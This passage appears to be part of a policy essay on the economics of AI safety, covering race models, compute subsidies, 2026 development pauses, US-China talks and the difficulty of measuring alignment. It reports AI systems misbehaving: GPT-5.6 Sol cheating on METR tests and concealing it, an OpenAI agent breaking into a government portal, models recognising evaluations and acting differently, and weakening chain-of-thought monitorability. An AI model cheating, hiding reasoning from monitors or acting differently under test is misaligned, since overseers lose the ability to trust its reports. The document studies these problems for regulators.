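A company also needs to owe tax before it can use an ordinary credit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, based on press reports rather than an official filing. Anthropic is closer to paying tax, with a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. But companies can generally set past losses against part of their later profits, and figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* imply that Anthropic had operating losses of more than $12 billion from 2023 to mid-2026.

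Companies can save unused research credits for up to 20 years, but a delayed credit is worth less. If a developer has to wait five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, the $47 million is worth $29 million to it today. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government would pay a company that owes no tax, or letting that company sell the credit to one that owes tax. Either change would restore the incentive. Both could be hard to defend politically, since people familiar with Anthropic's plans expect the company to be valued at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it goes public, according to Mint.

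Money may not be the main constraint. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, and OpenAI's superalignment team ran short of compute while the company was raising billions. Suppose a developer can rent a chip for $1 an hour and earn $3 an hour by using it to serve customers, but cannot get more chips. Using the chip for an hour of alignment research then costs the developer $3 in lost revenue. A 25% credit on the rent covers 25 cents, about 8% of that cost. The rate would have to be 75% to have the effect that 25% has in the model.

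## How competition between developers and countries changes the results

A developer that moves chips from serving customers to alignment research may permanently lose some of those customers to a rival. The model of the developer's choice omits this loss because it covers only one company at a time. In a race, how careful a developer can be without falling behind depends on how careful its rivals are, and this can change the effect of a subsidy or a better safety method.

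### A race that only one team can win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model an extreme case in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

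A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The smaller *µ* is, the more a team can gain by cutting corners. Ability decides most races when *µ* is large, but a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions when *µ* is small.

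Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the one race out of *n* that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

safety = µ/(e·n)

with a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its lead over the second team determines how safe it can afford to be. With a lead of Δ, it chooses

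safety = Δ/e

again with a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team could still overtake by taking more risk, but winning would no longer be worth it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

In a third case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. The table shows values calculated from the paper's formulas for races with *µ* = 2.

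| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it lowers the risk when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With *µ* = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

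The finding about information is a problem for policies that make developers disclose their progress, but it depends on the model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees winning.

Real races are also less extreme than the race model. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars, so coming second still has value. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one commenter objects that a team needs some safety just to build something that works. Tsoy's model, in which competition generally makes firms invest more in safety, fits that kind of safety better, while the race model fits failures that appear only after someone has won.

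### Two developers that would rather be careful

A smaller example shows why trust matters. Two developers each expect $1 billion of revenue from a new system, and each would lose $5 billion in a disaster. As before, a careful developer spends $161 million on safety and leaves a 2% risk of disaster. Its expected loss is $100 million, which brings its total cost to $261 million. A developer that rushes spends nothing on safety and leaves a 10% risk, for an expected loss of $500 million.

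If only one developer rushes, it gains $200 million of business by arriving first. The other loses $300 million, which is more than the first gains because some customers are put off by the rushed product and buy from neither. The table shows one developer's expected profit.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | $739 million | $439 million |
| Developer rushes | $700 million | $500 million |

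Each developer does best to be careful if its rival is careful and to rush if its rival rushes, but both prefer the outcome in which both are careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The careful outcome is also better for the public, because the chance of at least one disaster is about 4% when both are careful and 19% when both rush. But a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 61% likely to be careful too.

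If arriving first brought in $300 million instead of $200 million, rushing against a careful rival would earn $800 million. Each developer would then rush regardless of what it expected the other to do, and each would end up with $500 million instead of $739 million, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If rivals can check it, a promise not to rush may be enough in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma each developer would break it. A fine of just over $61 million for rushing solves the problem in both games, and no developer has to pay it if it works.

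Developers might therefore welcome a penalty that applies to all of them. The penalty would still leave each with a 2% risk when society wants 0.1%, because neither developer's own potential loss has changed.

### Cheaper compute and favoured developers

Governments can also influence a race through the price of compute. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance added together. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, which cancels the prize and may hurt everyone. The compute produces

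performance = B·(compute for performance)^β

safety = A·(compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* measure how much additional compute helps. The safety tax, *θ*, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

A developer that multiplies both kinds of compute by *c* multiplies its safety by c^(α − θβ). Cheaper compute therefore makes identical developers safer if *θ* is below *α/β* and less safe if it is above. When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold is *θ* = 1. If a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster then doubles both kinds of compute, its chance rises to 91.5% if *θ* is 0.5 but falls to 88.3% if *θ* is 1.5.

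The size of the safety tax also determines whether a tax on all compute would help or harm safety. The subsidy OpenAI wants for its data centres would have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured the safety tax for frontier systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be helpful and harmless improved in similar ways as they grew, which suggests that it is low. Those models were chatbots, and it may be much harder to keep a capable agent safe.

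A government could instead subsidise compute for one developer, as cloud companies already do for their partners. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the subsidised one can spend its compute on safety. This result depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that wants a more powerful AI for its own sake would keep improving performance even without a rival.

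Smaller subsidies are harder to get right, because even helping the more cautious developer can reduce total safety. Jensen and colleagues define the more cautious developer as the one that believes safety is harder to achieve. With cheaper compute, this developer improves both its safety and its performance, but its rival may move compute from safety to performance to catch up. The rival's cuts can outweigh the safety gain if the two were nearly equally cautious, because the rival then had a lot of safety work to cut.

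Subsidizing the cautious developer is the better choice when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. The rival probably spends little on safety anyway, and the subsidy makes the rival less likely to win. This holds only if no developer except the winner can cause a disaster. If any developer can cause one before the race ends, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale at Hugging Face, a reckless developer is dangerous even if it loses.

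Which developer to subsidise also depends on how caution is defined. If the cautious developer is instead the one that expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its less cautious rival. The subsidy gives the rival a lead, so it can relax a little, while the cautious developer is less willing to sacrifice safety to keep up. A government would have trouble telling these two kinds of caution apart. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, so exceptions are possible.

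Conditions on the money can avoid part of this problem. In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, quevivasbien, one of the three researchers, summarises their follow-up work on three instruments:

- A discount on compute that developers may use only for safety.
- A subsidy on all spending for developers whose plans an auditor certifies as safe enough.
- A penalty for developers that fail the same audit.

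All three do more for safety than a general compute subsidy, and the last two can do much more than the first for the same money. One likely reason is that a safety discount, like a tax credit for safety research, also makes the race more attractive. A disaster cancels the prize, so winning is worth more when disasters are rarer, and developers then spend more on performance.

An auditor certifies a developer based on the safety it will achieve after it receives the subsidy, so the government doesn't have to guess which company is the responsible one. A developer that was careful only while it was behind will not qualify. This works only if the auditor can tell from a spending plan how safe the result will be.

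### When better methods lead to faster releases

People sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. This already happens in the model of the developer's choice, where a developer with $5 billion at stake cuts its safety spending from about $161 million to $115 million when research doubles *k*. Its risk falls from 2% to 1%, but would have fallen to 0.4% if it had kept spending $161 million.

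A race can remove that gain. Suppose that safety work costs $10 million a month, so the original $161 million takes 16 months. With the better method, the developer would need about 11 and a half months to reduce the risk to 1%. But its rivals can use the published method too, so they will be ready sooner. If each month of delay costs the developer another $10 million in lost business, safety work in effect costs twice as much. The developer then does best to stop after eight months, at a risk of 2%, so all the benefit of the research goes into releasing the system earlier.

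This happens only if the method itself intensifies the race. If each month of delay had cost $10 million all along, the developer would have accepted a 4% risk with the old method, and the better method would still halve that risk.

Better safety methods can also lead developers to release systems they would otherwise have withheld. A system that earns $200 million before safety costs is not worth releasing with the old method, because the developer's spending and expected loss total $261 million. With the better method they total $165 million, so the developer releases it. The risk rises from zero to 1%, and the expected damage to society is $1 billion, five times what the system earns.

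Some of the industry's own policies are designed to let developers move faster as their safeguards improve. Anthropic has held back the general release of some new models until it can detect misuse better. OpenAI has proposed that developers advance past each level of capability only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Under such a rule, better safeguards allow faster progress while the accepted risk stays the same. This is still much better than advancing without safeguards, provided the threshold is strict enough.

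The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from studies of car drivers, who, unlike AI developers, do not compete with each other for customers. The evidence is mixed. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which fully offset the lives saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless.

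Research done for safety can also make a model more capable, an effect known as capability spillover. Suppose a method cuts the risk of disaster from 2% to 1%, but also makes the system powerful enough to do $200 billion of damage instead of $100 billion. Society's expected loss is $2 billion in both cases. The developer has no reason to be more careful with the stronger system, because it still has only $5 billion to lose.

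Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, replied to critics in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that holding it back would have slowed progress for a while but led to more abrupt change later. He also argued that researchers needed such basic methods before they could tackle harder alignment problems.

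Funders could favour alignment research that does little to improve a model's capabilities, such as monitoring that catches misbehaviour without making the model's answers better. But developers in a race have less reason to adopt such methods. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses computing power that a rival without monitoring can sell to customers. Developers adopt methods that help sell the product without being required to, and those methods may speed up the race. A rule may be needed to make every developer use the other methods.

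### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the two-developer example, continuing development is the best choice for a company that does not trust its rival. Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep.

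Industry employees also pressed for a slower pace in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Besides its two-week training pause in August, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports. It restarted that run on 28 August. In early September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps jointly with other developers, though some of them might refuse (Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026), citing Bloomberg). In 2023, he had rejected a public call for a pause.

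Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan: outside evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democracies, and finally an attempt at global coordination. He acknowledged some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

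TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed with Amodei within hours. Trump dismissed his concerns and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". An analyst told TheWrap that public investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's reputation for safety, which the essay strengthened. Restraint with a commercial motive can still be worthwhile, but it may last only as long as investors value it.

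Anthropic later delayed training its next models by six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to compliance, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic says it fixed over 18,000 security issues. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

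Freedom Bunker, a site that mocks Amodei's proposal, reports in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Google did not wait, and released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when training starts, and that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, though it still believes Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei has also said Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June,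 which would be a larger sacrifice.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* presents the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on developers. In November, the evaluator METR found that AI's help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. When a model helps to build its successor, a small lead can grow, so a developer that waits loses more than a few weeks of sales. Anthropic exempts safety research from the rule, but that exemption is hard to police because safety research can also improve capabilities, and the company itself decides what qualifies.

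In November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI promised to publish its own progress. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan includes no body to check compliance and no penalty, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. Publishing the figures could help rivals trust each other, but it could also show them how close the race is, which is the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

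Amodei hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and could set the same example from second place. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

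Older cases support that caution. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists helped keep genetic research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks, with Boeing's 737 Max. Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations. The pauses of 2026 show that commercial rivals can hold back for weeks or months, but each company decided for itself when to stop and resume, and none could hold the others to a pause.

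### Rules that stop at the border

A national law can bind every developer in one country, but companies and harm both cross borders. Australia, for instance, has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Governments may also avoid strict rules because they want their own companies to win, which Jensen and colleagues give as a reason national regulation of AI may fall short.

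A strict law is more likely to affect where a developer builds its next data centre than to make it move its existing operations, especially since governments already compete for new data centres with tax breaks. In the earlier example, moving to avoid the safety rule would save the developer $205 million, which would hardly cover the cost of abandoning data centres worth billions and persuading researchers to emigrate.

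Governments can reach foreign developers by making safety a condition of access to their market. If meeting a country's rule costs a developer $205 million, it will comply if it earns $400 million a year there, but leave if it earns only $100 million. The European Union has this leverage because its AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold there, wherever the developer trained them. Developers can also withhold products. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

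Restricting market access gives a government less control over a model that a foreign developer uses only internally. It also gives little control over open-weight models, such as those published by China's DeepSeek, because anyone can download and run them. A government can fine a cloud company that hosts one illegally, but it can hardly tax or inspect every private computer, and a foreign developer with no local assets can ignore a damages award. Export controls on advanced chips can slow the training of the next model, but they do not affect files already in circulation.

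Of these policies, research grants lose the least effectiveness when countries act separately. A Chinese developer can use a safety method published in Britain, and this helps people in both countries if it reduces the risk of a global disaster. But British taxpayers pay the whole cost, so each government has a reason to wait for another to fund the research. Any gains in AI capabilities from the research also spread to other countries.

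### America and China

Amodei argues that American developers have time for some delay, and he puts their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months. A 90-day waiting period equals a quarter to a half of that lead. Developers would actually lose less than that, because they could continue other work while they wait, but they would lose time again with each major new model. Amodei therefore wants to combine slower development with export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

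The race model suggests that export controls may not make the leader more careful if they also raise enmity. A leader whose rivals know its lead chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity. If export controls increase the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times has already described the September essay as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Measures that build trust could let the leader take more care without a larger lead.

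After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

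A channel for governments to share reports of AI incidents could prevent one from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

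Neither official statement limits what either country's developers may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. An agreement to slow down would also require each side to be able to check the other's training runs, and such inspections are much more intrusive than a telephone line.

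## Whether a regulator can measure alignment

Even an inspector with full access to a training run would need a way to tell whether the finished model is aligned. Every policy instrument faces the same problem. A tax on expected harm and an insurance premium both require an estimate of the risk. A court has to know which precautions would have made the model safer before it can find a developer negligent. An auditor needs a pass mark, and a tax office needs a definition of safety work before it can subsidise any. Strict liability requires less information, but a court can apply it only after an accident.

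Nobody can observe a 0.1% risk of disaster directly, so a regulator has to rely mainly on tests of how a model behaves. Tests of ability are easier to interpret than tests of alignment, because a model that breaks into a practice server has shown that it can. Alignment concerns what a model will do in situations that the testers may not have thought of, so good behaviour in a thousand tests does not guarantee good behaviour in other situations.

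### Paying for the score

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer measures only part of what it wants, rewarding that part can reduce the rest. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get better scores but less of what the test leaves out, such as curiosity. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the school is better off paying a fixed salary.

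Suppose a regulator pays AI developers $2 million for each point on a safety score, perhaps through a lower tax. The developer with $5 billion to lose has $161 million worth of researchers and chips for safety and cannot get more. Each million dollars' worth of real safety work raises the score by one point, while each million spent preparing the model for the test raises it by two points and leaves the risk unchanged.

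If the developer moves a million dollars' worth of effort from real work to preparation, it gains a point, which is worth $2 million, while its expected loss from a disaster rises by only $1 million. It keeps moving effort until shifting another million dollars' worth would raise its expected loss by $2 million.

| | No reward | $2 million a point |
|---|---|---|
| Real safety work | $161 million | $92 million |
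| Test preparation | $0 | $69 million |
| Safety score | 161 | 230 |
| Risk of disaster | 2% | 4% |

The score rises by 43% while the risk doubles. A reward below $1 million a point would have done no harm, because real work would still have been worth more to the developer than preparation. The example also depends on researchers and chips being scarce. If the developer could easily get more of both, a modest reward would pay for some extra real work too.

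Holmström and Milgrom suggest assigning easy-to-measure work and hard-to-measure work to different people. A government could do this by holding developers to measurable duties and paying independent researchers for work that nobody knows how to measure.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's general ability. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

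| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The model is accurate and its confidence matches its accuracy | 95.5% |
| ANLI | The model copes with language questions chosen to fool older systems | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives the sort of answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | The model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
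| Human jailbreaks | The model resists known tricks for obtaining harmful answers | −31.4% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | The model lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore improve its MT-Bench result by training a larger model and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They expect some researchers to describe capability work as safety work to win grants. Companies might do the same to claim a tax credit.

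If a benchmark mostly tracks a model's ability, a subsidy tied to it would pay for improvements that developers would have made anyway, and a tax that fell as the score rose would be lowest for the most powerful models. Whether a benchmark tracks ability can depend on the scoring formula. Of the two measures of confidence, for example, the Brier score mostly tracks ability because it also rewards a model for being right.

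Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The models they tested are also old by now. The tests they class as alignment tests measure which answers people like, which is a small part of whether a model can be trusted when nobody is watching.

Later work on AI agents found less consistent results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The three benchmarks with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the safest score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, in which models judge records of what agents did. AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model may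 look safe because it cannot finish the task.

R-Judge's usual score has a flaw that would matter if a law relied on it. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues could score. The link with capability again depended on the scoring formula. On the same records, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 for a measure that counts correct "safe" and "unsafe" answers equally, and 0.16 for one that counts only harmless cases.

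Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark. Across seven models, scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was close to zero. A regulator that compares half a dozen frontier developers has an even smaller sample than the original seven.

More benchmarks will not necessarily help. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 of them and concludes that they cover many risks but use immature methods. In several, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, so testing only whether agents can identify unsafe actions would miss the problem.

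### Models that recognise a test

A pass also means less if the model knew it was being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

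This shows what models can do when asked. They also seem to be thinking about tests unprompted more often. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also finds an increase in such reasoning across successive versions of a model in OpenAI's o3 line. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to compare developers. They probably understate awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

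The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. A test can also exaggerate the danger if a model behaves badly because it recognises that nothing in the simulation has real consequences.

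*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A law that requires audits has to specify whether the developer may release the model when this happens.

### Less readable reasoning and a disputed score

Evaluators can also look for signs of bad intent in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable it had broadly deployed. The company's own evaluations found a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can use the model's reasoning to detect problems, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new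 Astra model*.

If a regulator rewarded developers for models whose chain of thought looks innocent, developers could train models to write innocent-looking reasoning, and monitoring it would lose its value. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

METR made this comment after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbade. The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

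- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A law that applied strict duties to models with a time horizon above 48 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure and cover it otherwise, so lawyers would argue about how to score cheating. This test measured ability, which is supposed to be easier to measure than alignment.

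METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported visible misbehaviour, including cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning would be awkward to write into a rule, because a better result could mean either a safer model or a better-hidden problem. METR thinks that telling the two apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testing before release does not provide.

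### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a test result should change a regulator's mind. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned, and that a test catches 60% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the aligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Aligned | 45 | 855 | 900 |
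| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are misaligned, so a model that passes has about a 4.5% chance of being misaligned. This is a useful reduction, to less than half the original 10%. But if every misaligned model caused the $100 billion disaster, the risk of disaster would still be about 45 times a regulator's target of 0.1%. A single test would have to catch more than 99% of misaligned models to meet that target.

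A flag is more informative than a pass, because it raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 57%. But if a regulator withdrew every flagged model, 43% of the withdrawn models would be aligned.

Further tests help if their mistakes are unrelated. A second test of the same quality would cut the share of misaligned models among those that pass from 4.5% to 1.9%. Six such tests would bring it below 0.1%, but at least one of them would wrongly flag about a quarter of the aligned models. If the second test misses the same 40 models as the first, for example because they recognise both tests, passing it provides no further reassurance. If a test flags misaligned models only as often as aligned ones, a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being misaligned, the same as before the test.

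These percentages are invented, and a regulator would struggle to find the true ones. To learn how many misaligned models a test catches, researchers need models they know are misaligned. They can train some on purpose, as Anthropic did when it planted a hidden objective, but they cannot be sure that a naturally misaligned model would be as easy to catch.

### The case for imperfect tests

Tests have already changed an important decision. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The tests only had to find a failure serious enough to act on, which tests do better than proving that a model is aligned. The case is weaker evidence that tests would work on models that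 hide their faults, and the decision also depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on its own results.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could supply evidence that does not depend on the model behaving in tests as it does in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The method is promising because its mistakes may differ from those of ordinary tests, and a difference of this kind made the second test valuable in the example. But the model in this study had a fault that researchers had put there, and outsiders cannot use the method on a frontier model unless the developer gives them access to its internals.

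Independent evaluators can also combine weak pieces of evidence. METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reliably, but it used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

Regulators in other industries also rely on imperfect measurements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial audits, expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022. Yet Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that research has found its inspections improve audit quality. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central pool. These auditors reported more truthfully than those whom the factories chose and paid, and the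 factories they audited polluted less.

An inspector can find out whether a pollution auditor lied by measuring the same chimney with a second instrument. There is no comparable check on alignment that everyone trusts, so a regulator could make AI auditors more honest without making them much more accurate.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Guha and colleagues examine four common proposals for regulating AI. For each, they ask whether the technology to comply with it exists, whether the government could enforce it, and what it might damage.

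| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a system's properties | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to check what companies tell them | The burden may fall unevenly on companies |
| Registration of models or companies | The criteria may not match the risk | Many models to register, evasion, and several agencies to coordinate | Less independent evaluation |
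| Licensing | It is hard to set a standard without knowing how people will use the model | Supervision and enforcement | Protection of large companies from competition |
| Auditing | Evaluators lack uniform criteria | Auditors may not be independent | High costs, especially for small companies |

New York City's law requiring employers to have hiring software audited for bias shows how the lack of a standard can delay even a modest audit. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice, partly because so many people asked what an audit had to contain. The final rule, issued in April 2023, required audits to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Auditors can calculate these rates by counting who was selected, but nobody has an equivalent count for a model's intentions.

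Licensing depends most on measurement, because an official has to decide that a particular model is safe enough. Registration depends on it least, but a list of models does little by itself. The categories also overlap in practice. Guha and colleagues note that an audit works as a licence if the government must review it before a company can release a model.

They recommend that companies report harmful incidents and that a supervisory body like the one for accountants oversee independent auditors. They advise against a single new agency for all of AI, since at least eight agencies already have some authority over it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), an earlier summary of the same research, argues that the government should first learn more about the risks, because only a few private companies know about them.

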